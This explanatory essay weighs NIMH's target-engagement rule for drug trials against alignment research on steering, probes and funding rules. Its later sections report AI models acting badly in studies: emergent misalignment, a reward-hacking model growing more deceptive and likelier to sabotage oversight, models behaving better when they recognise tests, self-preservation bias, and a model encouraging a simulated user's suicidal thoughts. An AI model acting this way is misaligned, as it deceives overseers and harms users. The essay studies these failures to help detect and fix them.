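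The fast-fail programme has not yet produced an approved drug. This is weaker evidence against the rule than it sounds, because a team that won an R61 in 2015 would have finished its R33 around 2020 and still needed a confirmatory trial lasting several more years. Successful psychological treatments are even harder to count, because one such as Just Do You could spread through clinics without needing a regulator's approval.

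### Did patients wait?

Markowitz wrote in a New York Times article, which Mad in America quotes, that patients "cannot afford to wait 10 years or 20 years or longer" for neuroscience to produce results. Insel himself later estimated, in a 2017 interview that Torrey, Simmons and colleagues quote, that NIMH had spent about $20 billion during his 13 years as director. He said he did not think this had "moved the needle" on suicide, hospital stays or recovery.

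Insel was talking about neuroscience and genetics, though critics often quote this as a confession that the policy failed. He left NIMH in 2015, a year after the rule began. His admission is evidence that basic research had not yet led to practical benefits, but it is little evidence either way on whether trials should measure their targets. Insel drew a different lesson than the critics did, and in 2022 he was still advising NIMH to "double down on brain research".

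Gordon did not promise quick results either. At a schizophrenia conference in 2017, he said that the short-term path to better care was to use existing treatments more effectively and get them to more people. In his reply to Torrey, he pointed to more than 250 clinics offering coordinated care to people in a first episode of psychosis, none of which had existed five years earlier. These clinics are probably the best evidence that NIMH was helping patients at the time. But the NIMH paper he cited for their methods dates from April 2014, two months after Insel announced the rule, so the research behind those methods must have begun before the rule.

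Gordon also said that NIMH set its priorities in response to partners such as a federal committee on serious mental illness. Earley, who sat on the committee as a parent, objected in *Why Have The Feds Reduced Testing Of New Drugs For Treating Schizophrenia?* (2019) that it had never made any recommendation to NIMH about drug trials. When NIMH asked for comments on its plan for 2020–2024, it expected about 400 and received 6,233. According to Torrey, Simmons and colleagues, almost all the comments criticised the lack of clinical research, and the final plan added no clinical research.

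Patients did wait, in the sense that NIMH ran far fewer trials of drugs that might have helped them soon. Showing that the rule caused the wait would require naming a treatment that would have worked and that NIMH refused because it lacked a target. Torrey's candidate treatments come closest, but Gordon said they would qualify, and most of them have not yet been shown to work in a large trial.

### How did companies find the drugs approved since 2014?

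The record of the most useful new psychiatric drugs gives only mixed support to NIMH's bet on research that starts with a target. Few of the drugs can be clearly classified as having come from such research or from some other approach.

Some new psychiatric drugs were variations on existing ones. Brexpiprazole and cariprazine, both approved in the US in 2015, act on dopamine receptors much as an earlier antipsychotic does. Their developers knew the target well, but only because older drugs had already helped patients.

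Brexanolone, approved in 2019 for postpartum depression, comes closest to being a drug that came from basic science. Gordon used it as his model of how neurobiology leads to treatment. Torrey, Simmons and Dailey point out that it arrived 35 years after the basic research at NIMH. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that a funder can get new drugs this way if it is willing to wait decades.

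Esketamine, approved the same year for treatment-resistant depression, is a form of ketamine, an anaesthetic that doctors had used for decades. Researchers gave ketamine to depressed patients partly because they suspected that glutamate was involved in depression, and the patients improved within hours. Companies became interested because of this improvement, and scientists still disagree about how much it depends on the NMDA receptor.

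Xanomeline-trospium, approved for schizophrenia in 2024, is the most instructive case. Xanomeline activates muscarinic receptors, which respond to the brain chemical acetylcholine. Its first developers tested it in the 1990s as a memory treatment for Alzheimer's disease and noticed that patients taking it had fewer hallucinations and delusions. A small trial in schizophrenia later suggested a similar benefit. But xanomeline also activated muscarinic receptors outside the brain, causing nausea and vomiting that many patients could not tolerate. Another company paired it with trospium, which blocks these receptors but hardly enters the brain. The pomaglumetad team proposed the same kind of remedy for their drug's side effects.

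The unexpected effect on symptoms gave researchers much of their reason to try the drug in schizophrenia, but they needed to know the receptor to work out how to separate the benefit from the nausea. They then judged the drug by its effect on symptoms in the large trials that led to its approval.

NIMH's rule would have allowed an application to test a drug like this. An applicant could have named the muscarinic receptors as the target, and in 2019 Gordon was citing NIMH-funded work on muscarinic drugs, though for thinking and memory in schizophrenia rather than psychosis. The project would have been at risk at the go/no-go test. Nausea shows only that xanomeline has reached receptors in the gut, so the team would probably have had to rely on a downstream signal, such as an EEG rhythm, to show that it had reached those in the brain. If that signal had been as unreliable as the ones in the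 autism trial, NIMH could have ended the project despite the existing evidence that the drug helped.

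## What would target engagement mean in a language model?

Alignment researchers want AI models to behave as intended even in situations that nobody tested. Much of their work concerns language models, which are a kind of neural network. Developers first train a model to predict text in a huge body of writing, then train it further to act as a helpful and harmless assistant. To check whether a new training method has made the model safer, they usually count its bad answers to a set of test prompts before and after training, but a lower count doesn't show whether the improvement will last.

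In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), researchers built models with a known bad behaviour and tried to remove it. Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, often suppressed the behaviour only shallowly, so later training easily brought it back. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, suppressed it more strongly but sometimes made smaller models less capable. A test given straight after fine-tuning could easily have missed that the suppression was shallow.

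### Translating NIMH's terms

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something meaningful, such as sarcasm or flattery. The simplest pattern is a direction, a fixed list of weights *v*. To measure how strongly it is present, researchers multiply *v* and the activations *h* entry by entry and add up the results, written ⟨*h*, *v*⟩. A measure of this kind is called a probe. Researchers can also push the activations along the same direction, which is called steering:

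$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number *α* sets the strength of the push, and a negative *α* pushes the other way.

| NIMH's term | In the aticaprant trials | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The drug | A training method, or a direct edit to activations |
| Dose | 10 mg a day | The amount of training, or the steering strength *α* |
| Target | The kappa receptor and, further along, the brain's response to reward | An internal representation, such as that of a malicious character |
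| Target engagement | Receptor occupancy on PET, or activity on fMRI | A measured change in the representation |
| Outcome | Anhedonia and depression | Behaviour, in tests and outside them |

Training and steering need different evidence. A training method may not change the representation its designers intended, so they have to measure engagement. Steering changes the activations by construction, like a drug delivered straight to its receptor, so the open question is whether behaviour changes as a result. Some methods combine the two. *VSPO* (2026) describes steering a model during reinforcement learning to make the change in behaviour more persistent.

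### OpenAI's persona features

The most detailed example comes from OpenAI. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then looked for its cause inside the model.

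They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of components, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. Their search went as follows:

1. They gave GPT-4o 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour (one asked what it would do as ruler of the world), before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
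2. They took 1,000 features with large increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each one.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They steered the misaligned models away from these features to see whether their answers improved.
5. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly, to judge what it represented.

The strongest feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature's rise perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the team's main comparison.

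In NIMH's terms, Wang and colleagues observed that the intervention, harmful training, affected the target by raising the feature's activity. They then changed the feature directly to test whether the target affected the outcome. The aticaprant team could not do this and had to rely on a weak correlation between brain change and symptoms.

The experiment still doesn't show how much of the harmful training's effect passed through this feature. Steering a model strongly away from villainous characters might improve its answers whatever had made them bad. A stricter test would return the feature to exactly its level before fine-tuning and count the remaining misaligned answers. The toxic persona also seems to be only part of the mechanism. Steering towards it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and no single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviours as the fine-tuned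 models.

The best argument for measuring the feature is that doing so sometimes revealed a problem the behavioural test missed. The team trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared in the test only once the share of bad examples reached a threshold, which ranged from 25% to 75% depending on the subject, but the toxic persona was already clearly more active at 5%. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

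The 5% result shows only that the feature gave an early warning about a kind of training data, because each mixture produced a separate model. It does not show that a particular model would later misbehave, and the models trained on 5% bad data may have been safe.

Wang and colleagues also repaired the model they had trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it for only 35 steps, with four good examples in each. Misalignment fell to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice. But after a longer course of repair, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The two treatments scored nearly the same on the misalignment test, even though health advice had left more of the original fault in place.

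The researchers acknowledged that they had chosen a fairly easy case. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, a simple grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief enough that the model's representations probably stayed much the same.

### A large change is not always an important one

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search in four smaller models with public weights. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, which served much the same purpose as a placebo group. Both models had learned about medicine, for example, so differences between them were more likely to come from the harm in the advice.

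From the 200 features that had risen most in each subject area, the team picked candidates whose descriptions suggested traits such as jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety training), manipulation or sarcasm. As a further control, they steered with 50 features chosen at random from the same lists. In the three models for which the team gave figures, the random features caused coherent misalignment at average rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features, so steering in general doesn't explain the effect.

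Even so, only about 20% of the chosen features caused misalignment, and how much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour. A developer therefore could not infer from a large change in a representation that the change mattered. The same problem arose with the ventral striatum, where aticaprant and pramipexole had effects of similar size but very different clinical results.

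In two of the models, the features that were best at causing misalignment could not reliably remove it. Other features were better at removing it. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening a feature linked to the model's description of itself as an assistant cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% after harmful medical training. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one jailbreak feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while harmful fine-tuning never produced more than 35%. Steering can evidently push a feature further than training does, so a large steering effect doesn't show that training worked through the same feature.

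### The Assistant Axis

Whereas OpenAI's team looked for whatever harmful training had changed, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) started with a target in *The Assistant Axis*, the representation of the assistant character that developers train models to play. They asked three open-weight models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They then subtracted the average of all the roles from the activations of the model's normal assistant character, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

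They first used the axis only to observe. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing. They drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. To test whether drift predicted harm, the researchers had models answer an innocuous question in one of the 275 roles, then gave them a harmful request. Models further from the assistant end tended to give more harmful answers. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. The role also mattered, since models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

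The researchers then changed the target directly, using a method they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the model's position on the axis falls below a threshold *τ*, the cap moves it back to *τ*; otherwise it does nothing. The threshold was about the typical value for the normal assistant, and the cap acted on several neighbouring layers at once. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that try to draw them out by assigning the model a role, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. It also reduced harm in individual conversations, including one in which Llama 3.3 70B had drifted into encouraging a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

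This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour, though the 60% reduction is probably somewhat optimistic because the team chose the threshold and layers partly by their results on the same kind of prompt. Without the cap, the role-playing prompts drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, so even a 60% reduction would leave about 26% to 35% of answers harmful. Some harm must arise by routes that capping these layers does not block, so a reading near the assistant end of the axis would be a poor surrogate endpoint for safety.

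### When steering changes something else

An edit can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, a method that finds directions for traits such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). In preventative steering, one use of these vectors, developers add a trait's vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the weights need to shift less towards the trait to fit the training data. They remove the vector afterwards.

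In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination and steered them at strengths from 0 to 3. They measured hallucination and also ran HarmBench, a test of how often harmful requests succeed. The table's first column shows the trait the vector was supposed to reduce.

| Model | Hallucination score at full strength | Harmful requests that succeed, no steering | Harmful requests that succeed, full strength |
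|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The unsteered models had already scored between 89% and 100% on the traits, so the vector had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. This side effect was mostly welcome. Tang and colleagues suggest that the training data had weakened the models' refusals and that steering partly counteracted this. But steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests on Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%, while the same model improved slightly on another safety test. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once and gave no confidence intervals, so such small differences may be noise, but the hallucination vector's effect on refusals is too large and consistent to dismiss as easily.

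The Alzheimer's drug semagacestat had a similar problem, because the enzyme it blocked acted on many other proteins. A vector's label describes what researchers were looking for when they made the vector, and they have to measure its other effects separately.

Setting the dose is difficult too. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards several personality traits at the same nominal strength raised carelessness by 81 points on a 100-point scale, but raised an antisocial trait only from 7.7 to 12.6. The paper concludes that safety training had made the model resistant. That may be right, but a vector that captured the trait badly could give the same result. *Persona Dosing* (2026) lets the user request a trait score, then calculates the strength needed to reach it. This makes steering more predictable, but a dose defined by its effect on behaviour can't also be independent evidence about the mechanism.

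In Tang's experiment, stronger steering was not always safer. On Llama, the success rate of harmful requests fell to a minimum of 14.5% at a steering strength of 2.25, then rose at higher strengths. Testing only one strength could have led researchers to the wrong conclusion, as could testing only one dose of TS-134, the schizophrenia drug that seemed to work only at its lower dose.

### When a model recognises the test

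Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can make behavioural results misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises and 20% of the tests it doesn't. If it recognises a fraction *a* of them, the rate of misbehaviour that researchers measure is

$$0.02a + 0.20(1-a)$$

When the model recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 16.4%. If new training raises recognition to 60% and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 9.2%. The developers would report a 44% cut in misbehaviour, although the model would behave as before whenever it did not recognise a test. Depression trials have a milder version of this problem when patients tell a clinician what they think she wants to hear.

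Developers have begun to look for this awareness inside their models. Anthropic described one such search in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing report it published with the model in April 2026. Its researchers used a tool that turns activations into short plain-language descriptions. They applied it to simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing. Of the model's turns, 83.0% showed no sign of evaluation awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed it, in most cases without the model mentioning it in its own text. In one conversation, a user on an illegal marketplace tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the tool described its activations as a "safety evaluation context".

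For comparison, the researchers checked about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's everyday coding with the model and found such signs in only seven (about 0.3%). Coding is very different from selling uranium, though, and Anthropic acknowledged that high-stakes conversations with real users might produce more false signs.

They then tested whether awareness affected behaviour. They built three vectors from matched prompts that differed only in whether an agent recognised a test, was under monitoring, or behaved differently when observed, and steered an early version of the model away from each. As a control, they steered with vectors made from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving. Suppressing awareness made the model mention testing less often and moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with users who wanted help to do harm. Deception rose only slightly, and no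 conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

On this evidence, awareness made Mythos Preview look somewhat safer than it was, but did not account for most of its good behaviour. Both conclusions are uncertain. The vectors might also have weakened the model's general caution, much as the hallucination vector affected refusals in Tang's experiment, and the control with irrelevant vectors can't rule this out. On the other hand, the steering may have left some awareness in place, since the researchers could not make it much stronger without disrupting the model's output. Pomaglumetad's developers faced a similar limit when nausea made higher doses impractical.

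*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, tests whether models favour their own survival over better alternatives, and found that suppressing awareness did not increase self-preservation in the two models where the researchers could make the comparison. This is evidence against the idea that those models were hiding it, but we can infer little from it about other models or other kinds of misbehaviour.

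The problem persists in newer models. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called one favourable result "confounded" because the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the card at length in *Claude Opus 4.6*, predicted that later Opus models would recognise tests more often and mention it less. So far the pattern is mixed. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more than earlier models, but in its card for Mythos 5 it said that awareness of being tested was significant and "not always verbalized".

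A model may recognise tests without scheming, which means hiding its real aims from its developers. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering a model with sycophancy features raised its measured evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming features. Fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic had a similar effect. A model may notice cues about a test because training has taught it to work out what people want. Its behaviour would still differ between tests and real use, but developers would need a different remedy from the one for scheming.

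### What researchers can do to a model but not to a patient

Target engagement should be much easier to establish in models than in people, because developers can read every activation in a model, while nobody can count the dopamine molecules in a living patient. Developers can also run the same prompt with and without an edit and compare the answers, whereas a drug trial can't observe the same patient treated and untreated at the same time.

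Researchers can also use edits to test mediation more directly than drug trials allow. They can keep the new training, set the target back to its old value and see whether the improvement disappears.

Experiments on models can also be very large. Lu and colleagues combined 2,750 opening exchanges with 440 harmful questions, producing about 1.2 million answers, to test whether drift predicted harm. The aticaprant trial's brain result came from fewer than 90 people. Researchers who study models can therefore use placebo-like controls, test several doses and repeat experiments. When they run each condition only once, as Tang's team did, the reason is more likely to be limited time or computing power than anything about the model being tested.

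These advantages are mainly available to people with access to a model's internals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of evaluation awareness in the self-preservation study (42.6%) and a low rate of self-preservation (12.7%). Because the researchers could not steer the model, they could not tell whether it lacked the bias or had concealed it after recognising the test.

### How far can researchers trust an internal measure?

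Researchers can read an activation exactly without knowing what it means. A PET tracer for the kappa receptor binds to a molecule that chemists had identified by other means. With a language model, researchers usually decide what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. Vetter and colleagues relied on machine-written descriptions and their own inspection, and acknowledged that this method was subjective and could miss relevant features.

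One way to check a measure is to compare it with another measure of the same thing. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a separate probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and correlated only weakly with the tool that describes activations in words. At least one of the two must often be wrong, or they measure different things. Elsewhere in the card, probes for emotions such as sadness had correlations of 0.18 to 0.46 with ratings of the emotions in the model's answers. Correlations alone can't show whether the model's text leaves out something present internally or the probes are just inaccurate.

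The choice of comparison text also matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) sets out to study six open-weight models in real users' conversations and standard test questions. Test questions tend to be tidier and cover different subjects, so a probe could respond to these differences and still appear to detect awareness. Matched prompts, like those Anthropic used, reduce this risk.

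Measures can also miss a representation that exists. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a trait direction that the standard method could not find in a model. The researchers recovered it by using the vector from a related, fine-tuned version. If they had tried only the standard method, they might have concluded that the model had no such representation, much as spinal fluid levels wrongly suggested that semagacestat did nothing in the brain.

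Some evidence suggests that these representations are stable. Lu and colleagues found that the main dimension of character, running from fantastical roles to assistant-like ones, was nearly the same in all three of their models, with correlations above 0.92. The next two dimensions matched less well. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early stages of a model's training could mostly still steer the finished assistant. However, early versions of the "evil" vector had almost no effect, which is worrying for anyone who wants to track malicious tendencies during training.

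Stability matters because the treatment in alignment research is usually more training, which can alter the representations that the probe reads. A drug that blocks the kappa receptor doesn't change what the PET tracer binds to. But if fine-tuning changes what a direction represents, a lower reading afterwards may mean either that the trait has weakened or that the probe no longer measures it. Wang and colleagues expected their method to work partly because their fine-tuning was short, and suggested that longer training might need different tools. The risk is greater when developers train a model to score well on an internal measure, because the model can learn to do so without the change in behaviour that a good score used to indicate.

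## Should funders of alignment research demand evidence of mechanism?

No major funder of alignment research appears to require evidence of mechanism. Funders mostly ask for work that is relevant and likely to matter in practice, and let applicants decide how to show that a method works. A funder could write a rule like NIMH's in several ways, some much riskier than others.

### What funders ask for now

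The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with money from other governments, charities and AI companies. The institute says the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The first of its five criteria for outline proposals was relevance to the project's objectives. *Our priority research areas* sets out two objectives: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and designing systems that don't attempt such actions. A team could contribute to either without explaining what its method changes inside a model.

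The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications. Applicants first sent an outline, then the institute invited a shortlist of 101 to submit full proposals and announced 60 grantees. This differs from NIMH's two-phase award because the institute made both decisions before the funded research began. When only about one applicant in thirteen succeeds, people will quickly add claims about mechanism to their proposals if doing so improves their odds, whether or not they think mechanism matters.

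Other calls are similar. The institute's smaller Challenge Fund asked for "clear pathways to impact" and for research that would not otherwise happen. In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) issued *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which listed research areas and offered roughly $40 million over five months for grants of many sizes. Schmidt Sciences comes closest to asking about mechanism. According to the listing *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, its 2026 call invited work on the "understanding, prediction, and control" of risks from advanced AI. Understanding is only one of those aims, so a project on control alone would seem to qualify. Reviewers for any of these funders may still ask how a method works, and an individual grant agreement could set a milestone about it.

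A funder's rule would also not apply to much of the field's research. Anthropic and OpenAI help fund the Alignment Project, but they do a lot of alignment research themselves and don't need grants for it. Similarly, NIMH's rule didn't cover the VENTURA trials of aticaprant because a company sponsored them.

### The case for a requirement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a prominent argument for looking inside models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the method he hoped for to a doctor using a scan to diagnose a disease, prescribing a treatment, then scanning again to see how the treatment is going. In NIMH's terms, the second scan would test target engagement. He expected such checks to become an important part of how companies test their most capable models.

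One reason to want the second scan is that models can recognise behavioural tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model that recognised a test to behave better in it. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so behavioural tests can rank models usefully even when they give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. But if the error can go in either direction, developers can't correct for it just by knowing that the model recognised the test.

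A fix that nobody understands may also stop working when conditions change. If developers know that training weakened a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear, they have some reason to expect more honesty in conversations unlike any they tested. But if they know only that the model gave better answers to 200 test questions, it may have just learned to answer questions of that kind.

Internal measures would also make failed methods more informative, as they can in drug trials. The benefit is probably larger in alignment, where researchers can edit the target directly.

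Some later proposals would require more than test scores, but not quite evidence of mechanism. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers should be able to make four claims before they continue building advanced models: that training gave the model no incentive to undermine its developers' control, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it in internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning aimed at it. A developer could perhaps support all four by inspecting training data, transcripts and monitors, without knowing which representation keeps the model honest.

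### The case against

Methods often prove useful before anyone can explain why they work, as lithium did. Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a related conclusion about their own field in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They described turning away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and towards problems where they could measure their progress on specific tasks. They still wanted to use models' internals, but to judge each technique by whether it helped. If specialists in mechanism work this way, it would be odd for a funder to hold everyone else to a stricter standard.

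Time is also short, and an R61 can last two years. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi notes that OpenAI scrapped the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing Astra. A team that spent two years explaining a method might finish with a good account of models that nobody uses any more. But experiments on models are much faster than trials in patients, so a funder could set the first deadline weeks or months away.

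Requiring evidence of mechanism would also steer money towards what researchers can already measure. They have probes for sycophancy and malicious personas, but no obvious probe for whether people can supervise an AI system whose work they don't understand. One of the Alignment Project's two goals is to stop dangerous actions that a system does attempt. A team working on this might build a better monitor or a more secure test environment, which would leave the model unchanged and so have no internal target. A funder could define "target" broadly enough to include the monitor's detection rate, but then the requirement would add little to an ordinary test.

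Amodei's essay gives a reason against a strict rule. He wanted developers to keep internal measures separate from training, because a measure they train on is no longer an independent check. If a funder pays only when a probe's reading changes, researchers have a reason to train the model until it does.

### Selecting methods by results alone

The best recent evidence that alignment research can progress without explanations is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which came out in August. The researchers built AI agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them search for training methods that reduce ten failures in small open-weight models:

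- sycophancy, hallucination, deception and concealing uncertainty
- jailbreaks and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in material that the model is processing)
- power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants)
- social bias and privacy violations

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method had closed:

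$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average.

Chen and colleagues selected the methods almost entirely by outcome. Before each attempt, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its motivation and procedure, which the researchers froze to prevent later changes. A monitoring model checked that the code matched the description and used no forbidden data. No step tested whether the motivation was right, so the agents never had to show what NIMH calls target engagement. The leaderboard excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and ranked the rest by benchmark score. From the leaders, the researchers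 picked the method that did best on another benchmark, hidden from the agents, and tested it on larger models and in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

The methods worked rather well. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri is the most convincing test because the researchers did not use it to choose the methods. On Petri, the selected methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the variety of tests probably explains much of the success.

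The comparison with human researchers is of limited use. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method, found after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise in the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the 85% that the agents closed with an average of 20% for six human proposals, but the agents' method was only 20% better than the best of those proposals. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that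 people could refine what the agents find.

The claim that the methods preserved general ability also needs qualifying. The check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten of the reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the one for deception. Each fall was small enough to be chance, but ten falls out of ten would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries if the comparisons were independent. (They were not entirely independent, since some failures shared a target model.)

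A measure of mechanism could have helped here. The deception benchmarks pressure a model to state something it believes to be false. A model that follows its instructions less closely might resist that pressure without becoming more honest. Nobody has shown that this happened, but better scores on such tests can't easily rule it out. The study also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters because later training can undo a shallow fix.

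Mechanistic research still contributed to the methods. For jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to a direction in the activations that earlier researchers had linked to refusal. For sycophancy, they used steering to produce cleaner training examples. Selecting by results is easier when someone has already funded the research that suggests what to try.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 optimised for Petri this time, so Petri no longer gave an independent check. But the researchers rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise tests. That comes close to a required secondary measure, and it shows that a fast, outcome-driven search can include one.

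### One grant under four rules

A hypothetical university team wants £600,000 over three years for a training method to reduce deception. The team thinks models lie under pressure because a representation of what the user wants to hear overrides what the models believe, and it plans to weaken that representation. To measure target engagement, it will build a probe from matched prompts. After training, it will restore the representation to its old level to see whether the lying returns. The outcome measure is how often the model lies in tests that the team didn't use for training.

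The four rules differ most when the model lies less but the probe does not move:

| Evidence of mechanism is... | What happens to the grant | Nearest equivalent at NIMH |
|---|---|---|
| a condition of further funding | It ends after the first phase | R61/R33 awards |
| a required secondary measure | It continues, and the team reports the mismatch | Effectiveness trials |
| the purpose of a reserved share of the budget | It continues, and the funder can pay another team to find the cause | Developing the ketamine imaging method before testing pomaglumetad |
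| a condition of deployment only | It continues, but a developer must explain the method before releasing a model that relies on it | Confirmatory trials, loosely |

No alignment funder has compared these rules, so any prediction of how they would perform is an inference from NIMH's record, experiments on models or invented numbers.

### Ending the grant if the probe does not move

A strict gate saves money that the funder can spend on other projects, but it pays off only with a good probe. Suppose a funder has £12 million, enough for 20 grants like this one, and a quarter of the proposed methods really work. With no gate, it gets five working methods. Now suppose the first phase costs £200,000 and the second £400,000, and the probe passes 40% of the methods that don't work. If it passes a share *s* of those that do, and the funder spends what it saves on more projects of the same quality,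 the number of working methods that reach the end is

$$\frac{12 \times 0.25s}{0.2 + 0.4(0.25s + 0.75 \times 0.4)} = \frac{3s}{0.32 + 0.1s}$$

The gate produces more working methods than no gate only if *s* is above 0.64. If *s* is 0.70, the funder gets 5.4 working methods, a small gain. If the probe is no better than chance and passes 40% of all methods, the funder gets 3.3.

NIMH's experience suggests that funders tend to require such a test before they know how good it is. The fast-fail programme tested too few drugs to estimate how often a useful drug would pass its brain measures. Probes have a similar problem, since the features that change most during harmful training are often not the ones that affect behaviour. An alignment funder could at least learn faster how good a probe is, by testing it on models in which researchers had planted faults.

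The incentive to train against the probe is a worse problem for models than for patients, because a team can train its model to produce the reading it wants. Aticaprant's developers could not do that with a patient's ventral striatum. A funder could reduce this risk by judging the model with a second probe that the team has not seen, much as Chen and colleagues hid a benchmark from their agents. Even then, the rule would end the imagined grant if the model had become more honest through a mechanism the team had not predicted. NIMH's rule could have stopped work on xanomeline, a drug now approved for schizophrenia, for the same reason.

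### Measuring mechanism without making the grant depend on it

If the funder requires only the measurement, the team keeps its money and learns that its theory was wrong. It can then look for the real cause, or warn users that nobody knows why the method works. If the extra experiments add 10% to each grant, the £12 million would pay for about 18 projects instead of 20, and the funder would expect to lose half of one working method. The experiments could cost less than that, because the team already has the model and the prompts, and reading activations is much cheaper than scanning patients.

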